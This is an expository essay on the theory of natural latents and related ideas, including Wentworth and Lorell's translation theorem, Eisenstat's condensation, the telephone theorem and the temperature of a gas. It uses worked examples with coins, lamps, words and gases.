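Other mediators exist, such as the suit together with the rank of the first card. According to the theorem, every mediator determines the suit, so a natural latent is the *smallest* mediator. There are also other redundant variables, such as the colour, which either card shows. The suit determines all of them because it is a mediator, so a natural latent is also the *largest* redundant variable. Two natural latents therefore determine each other and differ only in how they label their values.

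The guarantee for Alice holds in only one direction. If Bob's latent includes the rank of the first card, he can recover Alice's suit from his latent, but she can't recover the rank from the suit. So a person who uses a natural latent could find it in an AI system's model even if much else in that model had no human counterpart.

Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to scientific theories. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory introduces latents that explain everything the two parts have in common. Then any natural latent over those parts in the old theory is a function of the new theory's latents, even though the old theorists didn't know what the new theory would be.

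### The converse

Alice can get the same guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob may use $X_1$ itself as his latent, which always satisfies mediation because someone who already knows $X_1$ can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. In the lamp example, this Bob believes that the left lamp controls the right one. For Alice's latent to be a function of his, it must be a function of $X_1$. But Bob might have used $X_2$ instead, so her latent must also be a function of $X_2$. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition.

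(The assumption that Alice's latent is a mediator matters here. A constant is a function of everything, so without that assumption she could get her guarantee with a concept that has no content.)

The converse is only about guarantees that hold for *every* possible Bob. If Alice knew more about him, for example that he never uses one observable to explain the other, she might be able to rely on some concepts that aren't natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell claim that natural latents are the most general answer if there are no further constraints.

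### Two thousand flips

Their worked example uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and these two batches are the observables. She takes the median of each batch, which amounts to noting whether heads or tails came up more often.

The bias is an exact mediator, because the flips are independent given the bias. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch shows it exactly and the second batch almost always has the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only the second batch lacks, on average, 0.058 bits of information about the first batch's majority. As a rough check, they note that a thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the majority is in doubt only when the bias is within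 about 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then up to 1 bit.

The theorem implies that the bias determines the majority to within $0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits. This bound counts the larger redundancy error twice. The other redundancy error is zero, so adding the two separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The true figure is about 0.041 bits, because the exact bias predicts the majority better than an estimate from 1,000 flips does.

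Neither the majority nor the bias is a very good natural latent. The majority is a poor mediator because it accounts for only about 0.9 of the roughly 3.9 bits of information the batches share. The bias mediates well, but one batch doesn't fully determine it. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) points out that someone who has seen one batch would always learn about half a bit more about the bias from the other. This is because the second batch doubles the data and so halves the variance of the estimate, which adds about half a bit. Longer batches don't help, because the first batch gives a more precise estimate but the second still halves its variance.

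Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition is stricter still. It uses the entropy of the latent given one batch, which is infinite if the latent is an exact real number, so we have to round the bias first. If the latent is the share of heads in the first batch, rounded down to a tenth, then knowing the second batch leaves about 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the latent, and the batches share about 1 bit of information that the latent doesn't explain. A more finely rounded latent explains more of the shared information but is harder to recover from one batch.

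All of these figures depend on grouping the flips. If each flip were its own observable, someone who saw a single head could be only 75% confident that heads was the majority, and would still lack 0.81 of the 1 bit needed to identify the majority. Any 999 of the first 1,000 flips would nearly always be enough to identify it, but this is a weaker form of redundancy. With batches, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, so batches of 100,000 flips would reduce it from 0.058 to about 0.006. Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds also get worse as the number of observables grows.

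A natural latent remains natural when the pieces it is defined over are grouped. If each small piece determines the latent, then so does each group of pieces, and if the pieces are independent given the latent, so are the groups. Grouping can also create natural latents, since correlations within a group no longer violate mediation.

### A shared division and a full explanation

Alice and Bob need only one pair of observables in common and can divide the rest of the world differently. If Alice uses small pieces and Bob uses groups of those pieces, her natural latent is still natural over his groups. But some divisions aren't related in this way. If Alice divides the lamp record by lamp and Bob divides it by evening, he needs no latent, because he can treat the matching of the lamps as a brute fact about each evening. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that Alice can find the history of her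 switch among his latents.

Bob's latent must also explain everything the observables have in common under his own model. If he leaves a tenth of a bit unexplained, the bound on his uncertainty about Alice's latent rises by only a tenth of a bit. Finding his latent may be harder in practice than meeting this condition. $\Lambda_B$ stands for all the variables Bob uses to explain these observables, taken together, and Alice's concept may not match any single one of them. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

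### When a natural latent exists

The theorem doesn't help Alice if no natural latent exists. An exact natural latent must be a quantity that can be determined from either observable alone and that accounts for everything the two share, which is why the badly wired lamps had none. Suppose instead that a deck has lost some cards, and the observables are its order before and after a thorough shuffle. The set of remaining cards is then an exact natural latent, because either order reveals it and the two orders are otherwise unrelated. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents in systems where some part of the state persists for a long time while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. Their standard example of an approximate one is the temperature of a gas.

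*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) connects this condition with two older measures. Gács and Körner (1973) asked how much information two people can extract with certainty if each sees only one of the variables. Wyner (1975) asked how much information a mediator must contain. The mutual information, the number of bits one variable reveals about the other, always lies between these two quantities. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

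For the badly wired lamps, which match on nine evenings in ten, they are far apart:

| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Extractable from each lamp with certainty | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.531 |
| Smallest exact mediator | 0.873 |

The smallest mediator is a hidden switch, and each lamp independently fails to match it on about 5% of evenings. Someone who sees only one lamp is missing about 0.30 bits of information about the switch's position.

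Even a little noise makes exact natural latents disappear. If the wiring is perfect except that a coin toss decides the right lamp's state on 1% of evenings, the mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but the extractable information drops from 1 bit to 0. So for almost any real system, only the approximate version applies.

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* works out how good an approximate natural latent can be for two normally distributed observables with correlation $\rho$. It measures redundancy error as the information one observable adds about the latent when the other is already known, which is never more than Wentworth and Lorell's measure. If the latent is an exact mediator, this error is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\rho)$ bits for one of the observables. At a correlation of 0.9, that is 0.46 bits, while the observables share only 1.2 bits. Allowing some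 mediation error as well can bring both errors to about 0.18 bits. As the correlation approaches 1, this balanced error rises only to about 0.21 bits, while the shared information grows without limit. Only closely related observables can therefore have a good natural latent.

### When the predictions differ slightly

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, which no two real agents do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that two agents' natural latents can be very different even when their predictions are close.

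In the example, a communication channel has an input and an output that are each a million bits long. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input. Bob is almost sure that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with a million. Alice's natural latent is the million-bit message, and Bob's is a constant, which has zero bits. Wentworth calculates that both latents satisfy the conditions to within about $2^{-30}$ bits, or a billionth of a bit. So no bound on the difference between two agents' natural latents can be proportional to the divergence between their predictions.

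It isn't clear how serious this problem is. Fifty bits is a small fraction of a million, but it corresponds to odds of a million billion to one, so Alice and Bob hold opposite convictions about the channel. If the channel stays the same, watching a single transmission would change the mind of whichever of them is wrong. Agents who have both seen plenty of the same data are unlikely to disagree this way. Still, the example rules out the simplest way of extending the theorem to real agents.

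The post considers several repairs, including a different measure of distance between predictions and a theory built around a single true distribution. The most developed repair allows only latents built by redrawing each observable at random from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, the two latents built this way still differ by about a million bits in content, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the observables. A later addition to the post proves a general bound for latents of this kind, though it weakens as the number of observables grows.

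*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) has a more positive result. It grew out of the question of what makes the redness of a red marker the same as the redness of a red car, given that redness may be a natural latent over the parts of each object separately. Suppose we are unsure which of several distributions describes the observables, and we take a weighted average of them. If a latent is approximately natural over the average, and small changes in the weights don't affect how well it fits, then it is also approximately natural over each distribution separately.

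The redundancy error for one distribution, however, can be as large as the error for the average divided by that distribution's weight. With two equally weighted distributions, the error at most doubles. In the channel example, Alice gives the broken channel a weight of $2^{-50}$, and $2^{-30}$ divided by $2^{-50}$ is about a million bits, so the bound does not rule out total failure. We therefore have more reason to trust a concept that holds up across several situations than one whose owner has almost ruled out all but one.

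The authors have had trouble with another part of the approximate theory. Some of their results allow *stochastic* latents, which may contain their own randomness, while the translation theorem uses *deterministic* ones, which each observable must determine. In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one does too. The proof relied on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, to which Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen then found a counterexample. At first the authors thought the problem might not be fatal, but after examining the code and the mathematics they gave a probability of more than 80% to a "fundamental and fatal flaw" in a large part of their theory. A year later they found a new proof, published in *Redux Stochastic Natural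 Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026). The translation theorem didn't depend on any of these results, because its proof doesn't use stochastic latents.

### Programs instead of probabilities

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) avoids the problem of shared predictions by not using probabilities. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that looks for the shortest programs that reproduce its data. In the story, a customer and a bartender are both Solomonoff inductors. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", and the bartender brings a drink that matches the customer's expectations. They have exchanged far too little information to learn each other's categories from scratch, so the match between their categories needs another explanation.

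The observables are now individual strings $x_1, \dots, x_n$, such as full records of particular drinks. A description splits into a common string $\Lambda$ and a separate string $\phi_i$ for each $x_i$, and a fixed machine outputs $x_i$ when given $\Lambda$ and $\phi_i$. The two conditions become:

- **Mediation.** $\Lambda$ and all the $\phi_i$ together are close to the shortest description of this form for the whole set of strings.
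- **Redundancy.** For each $i$, $\Lambda$ and $\phi_i$ together are close to the shortest description of $x_i$ alone.

If $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation to within $\epsilon$ bits and $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy to within $\epsilon'$ bits, then

$$K(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le O(\epsilon + \epsilon' + \log K(x)),$$

where $x$ is the whole set of strings. In other words, a short program can compute $\Lambda'$ from $\Lambda$. The same corollaries follow as before, so if the customer and the bartender both find natural latents over the same drinks, short programs translate each one into the other.

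This version states the natural-latent criterion in terms of compression. In Dennett's frame A, for example, the strings can be the two halves of the frame, with $\Lambda$ as the description of the bars and $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ as the exceptions in each half. Redundancy requires the bars to belong to a near-shortest description of *each half*, so they must save at least about as many bits in each half as it takes to describe them. At 25% noise they save about 85 bits per half, so the language needs a fairly short way of describing stripes. A real pattern only has to save as many bits over the data as a whole as it takes to describe the pattern once.

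The tiny-mixtures problem doesn't arise here, because there are no probabilities to disagree about. An actual input and output of a million bits each either match or they don't. The argument still assumes that the customer and the bartender observe the same drinks, already divided into the same instances, which the post calls its most egregious simplification. They must also use the same machine, or else add to the error the length of a program that simulates one machine on the other. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general, and the logarithmic error term, with its unspecified constant, could be large relative to a short string such as half a frame.

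Most sets of strings have no natural latent, so existence is again a problem. A reviewer of the post notes that it gives no rigorous examples, and suggests that one could probably construct some by running a complicated program on long random inputs and treating the program as the latent. The reviewer also objects that real categories depend partly on what an agent cares about. Two customers might group the same drinks differently if one cares only about alcohol content and the other only about colour, and the mathematics doesn't represent such preferences.

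### Which kinds of independence Alice gets

The theorem guarantees that if two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the same two observables and both use natural latents, their concepts translate into each other. Dennett's Brown and Jones had no such guarantee. The theorem also provides language-independence, exactly in the probabilistic version and up to the overhead of simulation in the algorithmic one.

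It still depends on starting choices. Grouping relaxes the requirement that two agents divide the data in the same way, and the algorithmic version removes the requirement that they share probabilities, but neither explains why they should start from the same data divided in compatible ways.

The theorem also leaves open whether any mind will use natural latents. Bob can keep believing in gremlins, and the theorem guarantees only that someone could recover the switch from them. Wentworth and Lorell add another argument to the one from narrow channels, though it too is only intuitive. They argue that a system whose reasoning has to survive the loss of any single input will tend to track information available from many inputs, and that a natural latent contains all of that information.

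## Three words that share a topic

We toss a fair coin to choose a topic, animals or tools. Each topic has two words, *cat* and *dog* for animals and *hammer* and *saw* for tools. We then write down three words, choosing each at random from the topic's two. One run might give "cat dog cat" and another "saw hammer saw".

Taken alone, each word is equally likely to be any of the four, so it takes 2 bits to encode, and encoding three words separately takes 6 bits. But a run never mixes animals with tools, so only 16 of the 64 possible sequences can occur. These are all equally likely, so a good code needs only 4 bits for all three words. Both criteria give exact answers here because there is no noise.

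### Codes that hide the topic

By the compression criterion, the runs clearly contain a real pattern. They take 4 bits instead of 6, and anyone who has seen "cat" can predict that the next word won't be "saw". It is less clear which concept the pattern involves. There are sixteen equally likely runs and sixteen codewords of 4 bits, so all $16!$ (about $2 \times 10^{13}$) one-to-one assignments of codewords to runs are optimal.

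One of these codes looks natural to us. Its first bit gives the topic (0 for animals), and its other three bits give each word within the topic (0 for *cat* or *hammer*, 1 for *dog* or *saw*). "Cat dog cat" becomes 0010. Another code is computed from these four bits. Its first three bits show whether each pair of neighbouring bits in the first code differs (1 if so, 0 if not), and its last bit copies the first code's last bit. "Cat dog cat" then becomes 0110. This code is just as short, but none of its bits gives the topic. To find the topic, we have to check whether the number of 1s in all four bits is even or odd, and knowing only three of them doesn't help.

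Only about one optimal code in 1,600 has a topic bit, meaning a position where all eight animal runs have one digit and all eight tool runs have the other. If Alice and Bob each choose an optimal code, they can translate whole codewords with a table of sixteen entries. But even if Alice's code has a topic bit, there may be no part of Bob's codeword that corresponds to it.

A defender of compression might also count the bits it takes to describe the code, but this doesn't clearly favour the topic code over the code that records differences. Both have simple rules, and which is shorter may depend on the description language. Counting these bits does favour simple codes over arbitrary ones, since an arbitrary table of codewords takes about 44 bits to specify and a simple rule might take fewer. But the code has to be described only once, so the saving hardly matters for a long record.

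### What a natural latent saves

The topic is an exact natural latent over the three words because we can determine it from any one word, and the words are independent once we know it. Any other natural latent over these words is the topic with its values relabeled.

The 2 bits that the short codes save come from the topic, and there is a general formula for this saving. Suppose $L$ is an exact natural latent over $n$ observables. By redundancy, each observable contains all the information in $L$, so

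$$H(X_i) = H(L) + H(X_i \mid L).$$

By mediation, the observables have nothing else in common, so

$$H(X_1, \dots, X_n) = H(L) + \sum_i H(X_i \mid L).$$

If we add up the first equation over all the observables and subtract the second, we get

$$\sum_i H(X_i) - H(X_1, \dots, X_n) = (n-1)\,H(L).$$

A joint description includes the latent once instead of repeating it in each of $n$ separate descriptions. This saves 2 bits for three words with a 1-bit topic, and 1 bit per evening for two well-wired lamps with a 1-bit switch.

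Every exact natural latent that isn't a constant therefore allows compression, at least when the record is long enough for the total saving to exceed the length of the code's description. Redundancy alone is enough for this, because without mediation the observables may share further information, which can only increase the saving above $(n-1)H(L)$. If redundancy is approximate, with each observable leaving up to $\epsilon$ bits of uncertainty about $L$, the saving is at least $(n-1)H(L) - n\epsilon$.

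The converse fails, since the record of the badly wired lamps compresses without a good natural latent.

### Paying by the question

The codes that hide the topic are optimal because we counted only the length of the whole record. They look much worse if we count how much of the record someone must read to learn just one word. The researcher Sam Eisenstat built his theory of *condensation* on this kind of measure.

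*Condensation*, an introduction to the theory, explains it with an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. Once a guest has asked all their questions, the clerks fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The clerks want to fetch as little text as possible, no matter how much shelf space the notebooks take up. A notebook on differential equations should be tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If each subject's notebook had its own copy of the material, a guest who asked about both would get it twice.

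A question is a set of words that someone wants to know. Each stored piece of information has a label, which is the set of words it helps to reconstruct. The pieces whose labels include a word must together be enough to reconstruct it. To answer a question, we read every piece whose label shares a word with it, and the score is the number of bits we read. Whenever we read a piece, we also read every piece whose larger label contains its label, so a piece counts only for the bits it adds to those.

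The score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the words in the question. A *perfect condensation* reaches this minimum for every question. Consider four ways of filing the three words:

- **Separate words.** Each word has its own 2-bit piece.
- **Shared topic.** The topic has the label {1, 2, 3}, and each word has a 1-bit piece for the choice within the topic.
- **Misfiled topic.** The topic has the label {2, 3}. Word 1 now needs a full 2-bit piece, because the topic is no longer among the pieces that can be used to rebuild it.
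- **One block.** A 4-bit codeword for the whole run has the label {1, 2, 3}.

| Question | Minimum | Separate words | Shared topic | Misfiled topic | One block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Words 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Only the shared topic reaches the minimum every time. The single block is just as good for someone who wants the whole run, but someone who wants one word has to read twice as much as necessary.

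### What cheap answers require

Eisenstat proved that a filing is a perfect condensation exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Any single word in a piece's label is enough to reveal that piece.
- Once we know the pieces with larger labels that contain a piece's own, the piece is independent of everything except pieces whose labels lie inside its own.

The first condition is redundancy, applied to each piece and the words in its label. The second is a version of mediation for information stored at several levels.

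Retrieving word 1 alone shows where redundancy comes from. With a perfect condensation, we read exactly 2 bits. Those bits must be enough to rebuild the word, which also contains 2 bits, so they can't include anything the word doesn't determine. Every piece we read must therefore be a function of word 1. The single block fails here because it also contains the choices of words 2 and 3.

The other condition is that a request for all the words together can be answered in no more bits than their joint entropy. If this holds, no information appears twice without a larger label to account for it. The separate words fail this condition because each contains its own copy of the topic.

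It is enough to check the questions about each word alone and about all the words together, because a filing that is perfect for these is perfect for every question in between. (The pieces we read for a smaller question always include the larger-labelled pieces above them, so the independence that holds for the whole filing also holds for this part.) Reading as little as possible to answer the question about all the words is the old demand for compression. In the perfect case, then, the only demand that condensation adds to compression is redundancy.

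### When two filings agree

Now suppose a second fair coin decides whether words 2 and 3 are in capitals, while word 1 is always in lower case. A run might be "cat DOG CAT". The three words no longer have an exact natural latent, because the topic is the only information that every word reveals, and it doesn't explain why words 2 and 3 always match in case. But they still have a perfect condensation. We give the topic the label {1, 2, 3} and the case the label {2, 3}, and file each word's remaining choice under that word.

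Eisenstat's agreement theorem concerns two perfect condensations of the same data, say Alice's and Bob's. For any label, each of them has a collection of all the pieces with that label or a larger one containing it. Under the theorem, Alice's collection determines Bob's, and vice versa. An approximate version covers condensations that score nearly as well as possible.

The theorem has to include the larger labels. Under {2, 3}, Bob might store whether the case "goes with" the topic, where capitals go with animals and lower case goes with tools. We can't learn anything about the case from this bit unless we know the topic. But anyone who reads the bit also reads the topic, and the two together determine the case, so Bob's condensation is perfect too. Alice and Bob can translate their topics directly, because no label is larger than {1, 2, 3}, but they need the topic to translate their pieces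 about case. Some of the freedom we had in choosing codes therefore remains for the smaller labels, but not for {1, 2, 3}.

The agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this theorem. Anyone can turn a natural latent into a condensation by filing the latent under all the observables and each observable under its own label. If the latent is exact, the condensation is perfect, and if both of the latent's conditions hold to within $\epsilon$ bits, every score is within $2\epsilon$ of the minimum. If Alice and Bob each do this with their own latent, the theorem implies that the two latents determine each other, because both have the largest possible label.

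In the other direction, any condensation yields a weaker kind of natural latent. We collect every piece whose label contains more than one word, which here means the topic and the case. This collection satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, because word 1 doesn't reveal the case. It is a *weak* natural latent, meaning we can still recover it if any one observable is missing. Here, any two of the three words reveal both the topic and the case.

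The pieces labelled with a whole group of words form a full natural latent over that group if they contain everything the words share. For words 2 and 3, this latent is the topic and the case together, which is 2 bits, while for words 1 and 2 it is only the topic. A single condensation can therefore contain different natural latents for different groups.

### Redundancy or retrieval?

Agreement seems to come from redundancy, with mediation ensuring that nothing shared is left out. Suppose Bob encodes the words in order, stating word 1 in full and then using 1 bit for each of the others. His code takes 4 bits, which is optimal. But word 1 is now the shared piece for all three words, so answering a question about word 2 takes 3 bits instead of 2, because word 1 also includes the irrelevant choice between *cat* and *dog* (or *hammer* and *saw*). The theorem about perfect condensations doesn't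 cover Bob's code, but Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem does, because word 1 is a mediator and Alice can therefore find her topic in it.

Requiring that answers take few bits to look up gives an agent a reason to have redundant concepts, which the translation theorem does not. Bob has to look up 3 bits about his gremlins every time he wants to know whether one lamp was on, whereas he would need only 1 bit if he had the concept of a switch.

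This reason depends heavily on how retrieval works. Suppose clerks could fetch a notebook written for exactly the set of words a guest asked about. They could then keep seven notebooks, one for each possible question, totaling 19 bits. Each answer would require fetching only the minimum number of bits. The notebooks would take up almost five times as much room, but this wouldn't matter because shelf space isn't counted. The notebook for words 1 and 2 could use any 3-bit code for the eight possible pairs, so the topic need not appear anywhere as a separate piece.

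Eisenstat's rule prevents this by requiring clerks to fetch everything with an overlapping label. *Condensation* calls this rule artificial and hard to justify except by the results it makes possible. The essay suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval. The best plan is to compress everything together if only storage matters, and to compress each answer separately if only retrieval matters. Shared concepts might emerge between these extremes. The theory also leaves out the work of calculation, which was Jones's main complaint about Brown's method.

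A different addition to compression shows that not every recoverability condition is strong enough. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, treats concepts as parts of an agent's total experience. The parts together must determine the experience, and each part must be recoverable from the experience and the other parts. Hu then measures how natural a split is by its "excess information". If we split a record $A$ into $B$ and $C$, this is

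$$K(B) + K(C) - K(A),$$

the number of extra bits we need to describe the two parts separately. A good split has little excess.

Suppose $A$ is a long record of three-word runs. We can split it into the list of topics and the list of word choices, with almost no excess. We can also write each run in the code that records differences, then put the first bit of every codeword in one part and the other three bits in the other. This split also has almost no excess and meets the recoverability condition equally well, but neither part reveals any topics. Hu proves that the number of splits with at most $\ell$ bits of excess is at most about $2^{\ell}$ times a factor that grows with the record's complexity, so many good splits may remain. To get agents to agree, Hu relies on a shared procedure for growing concepts, which lets one agent pass a concept to another by sending a small seed. Redundancy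 is a much stronger condition because it requires *each word alone* to reveal the topic.

### Whose questions?

In the perfect case, how often guests ask each question doesn't matter, because every answer already has the lowest possible score, but the list of questions still does. Suppose someone only wants to know whether each word comes first or second alphabetically within its topic. *Cat* and *hammer* come first, and *dog* and *saw* come second. The three answers are independent coin tosses, so this person's perfect condensation has no shared piece. It leaves out the topic, and adding it would not improve any score.

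Eisenstat calls the variables that a condensation starts from "given variables". According to *Condensation*, he avoided the word "observable" because dividing our observations into variables already puts a conceptual frame on them. The essay recommends thinking of the given variables as questions of interest to us. This makes it hard to overlook that a condensation, like a natural latent, depends on starting choices.

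The essay also reports that Eisenstat considers the theory of natural latents *too* objective, because it suggests that there is one universally correct way to represent things. He prefers to think of concepts as intersubjective, meaning that different agents can share them without there being a single correct scheme. But the essay points out that his mathematics doesn't reflect this preference. If the variables are fixed and a perfect condensation exists, there is a correct set of concepts, apart from differences in encoding.

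### When the match is looser

Often there is no perfect condensation, or even a nearly perfect one. For example, some data have shared information that only shows up when we look at several parts together.

Requiring one part to be enough is often too strict, even for familiar objects. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes an image of two red squares on a black background. Ideally, we would store one string for the idea of a red square, one for each particular square, and a main program that specifies how to use them. These strings are an efficient way to answer a question about all the pixels of one square. But answering a question about just one red pixel requires reading the same strings, which contain far more than a pixel's worth of information.

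Eisenstat has since weakened the requirement so that a single variable in a piece's label needn't reveal the piece, but any sufficiently large group of them must. If the labels in both filings also differ enough from one another, Alice's pieces and Bob's should still match one to one. Without that condition on the labels, he expects only that a small set of Bob's pieces will determine each of Alice's, and vice versa.

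He illustrates the looser kind of match with a random walk, in which a walker steps up or down at random each second. The given variables are the walker's positions at each time. Once we know the walker's position at one moment, the earlier and later parts of the walk are independent. We can therefore cut the walk at any moment, use the position there as a shared piece for the whole walk, and then cut each half in the same way. Every set of cuts works equally well for independence.

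Suppose Alice first cuts a random walk of 1,000 steps at step 500 and Bob first cuts it at step 480. The walk's position at step 500 has about 5.5 bits of entropy, and knowing the position at step 480 leaves about 3.2 bits of uncertainty about it. If Bob keeps halving the stretches between his cuts, he eventually cuts at step 512, and knowing the positions at both 480 and 512 leaves about 2.5 bits. Still finer cuts reduce the uncertainty further, but none of his coarse pieces has the same meaning as any of hers. The walk has an exact form of mediation but very little redundancy, since the position at one time gives little information about the position hundreds of steps away, and without redundancy the two sets of pieces don't match one-to-one.

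The algorithmic version of condensation, which uses strings instead of random variables, has trouble with an even simpler case. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string in which 70% of the bits are 1s. Ideally, one piece would record the 70% and a separate piece would store each bit. Given the 70%, each bit has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so 1,000 bits should take about 881 bits to store. But a stored string can't be shorter than 1 bit, so 1,000 separate pieces take at least 1,000 bits, and recording the 70% brings no benefit. We could store the bits in blocks of 100, which take about 88 bits each, but then we would have to read a whole block to answer a question about one bit.

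Eisenstat proposes letting the top piece assign probabilities to the contents of the other pieces, though this solution may be unfinished. An item with probability $p$ then takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which can be a fraction. In the example, a 1 takes about 0.51 bits and a 0 about 1.74, for an average of the 0.88 bits we wanted. The 70% is useful again, and each bit can have its own piece.

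## The temperature of a gas

We stipulated the probabilities for the lamps, frames and words. In Wentworth's main example of a natural abstraction, a box of gas, physics seems to supply them. Nobody can track the molecules for long, but a few numbers, such as the temperature, stay useful for prediction. In *The Plan*, Wentworth argues that these numbers are the same for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because they depend on how gases behave and very little on how minds work.

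He calls this approach *territory-first*. Researchers look for properties of physical systems that make particular summaries uniquely suited to them. The *mind-first* approach is to train neural networks of different designs on data from the physical world and look inside them for what they represent in common. Ideally, researchers would first learn how networks store the structure of their environment, and then use that knowledge to find that structure. Wentworth considers this approach much less developed. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* adds a third starting point, the guarantee that Alice can translate her concepts into Bob's. The hope is that all three lead to the same concepts.

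### How collisions erase information

*Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* describes a cubic metre containing one mole of argon at room temperature and asks what would change if we moved one atom by one ångström, about a third of the atom's diameter.

At that density, an atom travels about 3 micrometres between collisions, or ten thousand times its own diameter. If we are slightly wrong about its position, we will be slightly wrong about the angle at which it bounces off the next atom, and the resulting error in position grows until the following collision. Each collision therefore multiplies the error in position by roughly ten thousand. An error of $10^{-30}$ metres, far too small to measure, reaches the size of an atom after five collisions, which take about 40 nanoseconds. The error grows more slowly in pinball because the disks are close together. Heninger (2023) calculates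 that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold per collision, so it takes 12 bounces to go from the size of an atom to the size of a disk.

*Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator* explains the same process in terms of digits. As time passes, the large-scale behaviour of the gas depends on later and later digits of the initial positions and velocities. In the argon, predicting past each further collision requires about 13 more binary digits. Any real measurement has a limited number of digits, so prediction eventually fails.

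An error in our estimate of the total energy, however, doesn't grow, because collisions move energy between molecules without changing the total. The same is true of the number of molecules and the volume of the box. Once the other information is lost, the best available prediction uses these three quantities and the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which gives the spread of molecular velocities at a given temperature.

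More intelligence can't make up for the missing digits. Suppose someone defines a function from a million input bits to one output bit by tossing a coin for each possible input. We know the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits. That leaves $2^{50}$ possible inputs, and almost exactly half of them give a 1, so we have less than $10^{-15}$ bits of information about the output.

Besides energy, number and volume, a sound wave can also last through millions of collisions. Molecules pass momentum and energy to their neighbours but can't destroy either, so an uneven distribution takes a long time to even out. We need to know about the sound wave to predict the gas a millisecond ahead, but not a day ahead. The right summary therefore depends on how far ahead we want to predict, even if it doesn't depend on who is predicting.

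### Information at a distance

Before he worked on natural latents, Wentworth thought of abstraction as information that stays relevant far away, a view he presented in his slides for the Topos Institute. *The Telephone Theorem* makes this more precise by comparing the world to the game in which people whisper a message down a line.

Let $M_0$ be the original message and $M_n$ the version that the $n$th person hears. Each person hears only the previous one, so information about the original can never increase:

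$$I(M_0; M_1) \ge I(M_0; M_2) \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

A quantity that never rises and can't fall below zero must level off. Far down the line, then, each person passes on almost everything that the previous one still knew about $M_0$. For perfect conservation, there must be functions with

$$f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) \quad \text{with probability 1,}$$

and these must carry all the remaining information about $M_0$. We can take $f_n(M_n)$ to be the probabilities that someone would assign to the possible original messages after hearing $M_n$. If the next version is equally informative, those probabilities stay the same.

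For a gas, the messages are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times, and energy is one of the quantities that stay the same from one snapshot to the next. If physicists found another such quantity, they would have to add it to the list of conserved quantities. The messages can also be layers of air between a hot toaster and a distant thermometer.

The equality only has to hold in the limit. Suppose we cut two pieces of string to match an original, then two to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$ at every cut. No single string reliably preserves the original length. But the average length changes less and less from one generation to the next, and in the limit it differs from the original length by an error of standard deviation $\sigma$.

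One reader objected that the theorem is close to a tautology, since it shows only that we should keep the relevant probabilities and that we can't go on losing information forever. It doesn't provide a way to find the conserved quantities or guarantee that there will be only a few. The result also depends on which direction we follow the messages. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan imagined a house that beams *The Simpsons* in one direction and its occupants' heart rates in another. Wentworth agreed that different directions can give different abstractions.

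The theorem also needs a source of noise. If Newton's laws held exactly and nothing disturbed the box, each snapshot would determine all the others, so no information would disappear and the conserved quantity would be the complete initial state. *The Telephone Theorem* relies on quantum uncertainty, which chaos quickly amplifies.

Natural latents build on this idea. If information survives over many steps, we can recover it at many places and times, so it satisfies the redundancy condition. If it also satisfies the mediation condition, it includes everything that survives.

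### Two chunks of gas

Wentworth and Lorell check temperature against the two conditions by taking the detailed states of well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium as the observables. Suppose we know the gas's density but know only that its temperature is between 250 and 350 kelvin, with all values equally likely.

Mediation holds almost exactly. Given the temperature, each molecule's velocity is an independent draw from the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, and the forces between molecules reach only about a nanometre. In a sealed box with a fixed total energy, more energy in one chunk means slightly less elsewhere, but two chunks of a million molecules each in a box of $10^{23}$ share only about $10^{-34}$ bits of information as a result.

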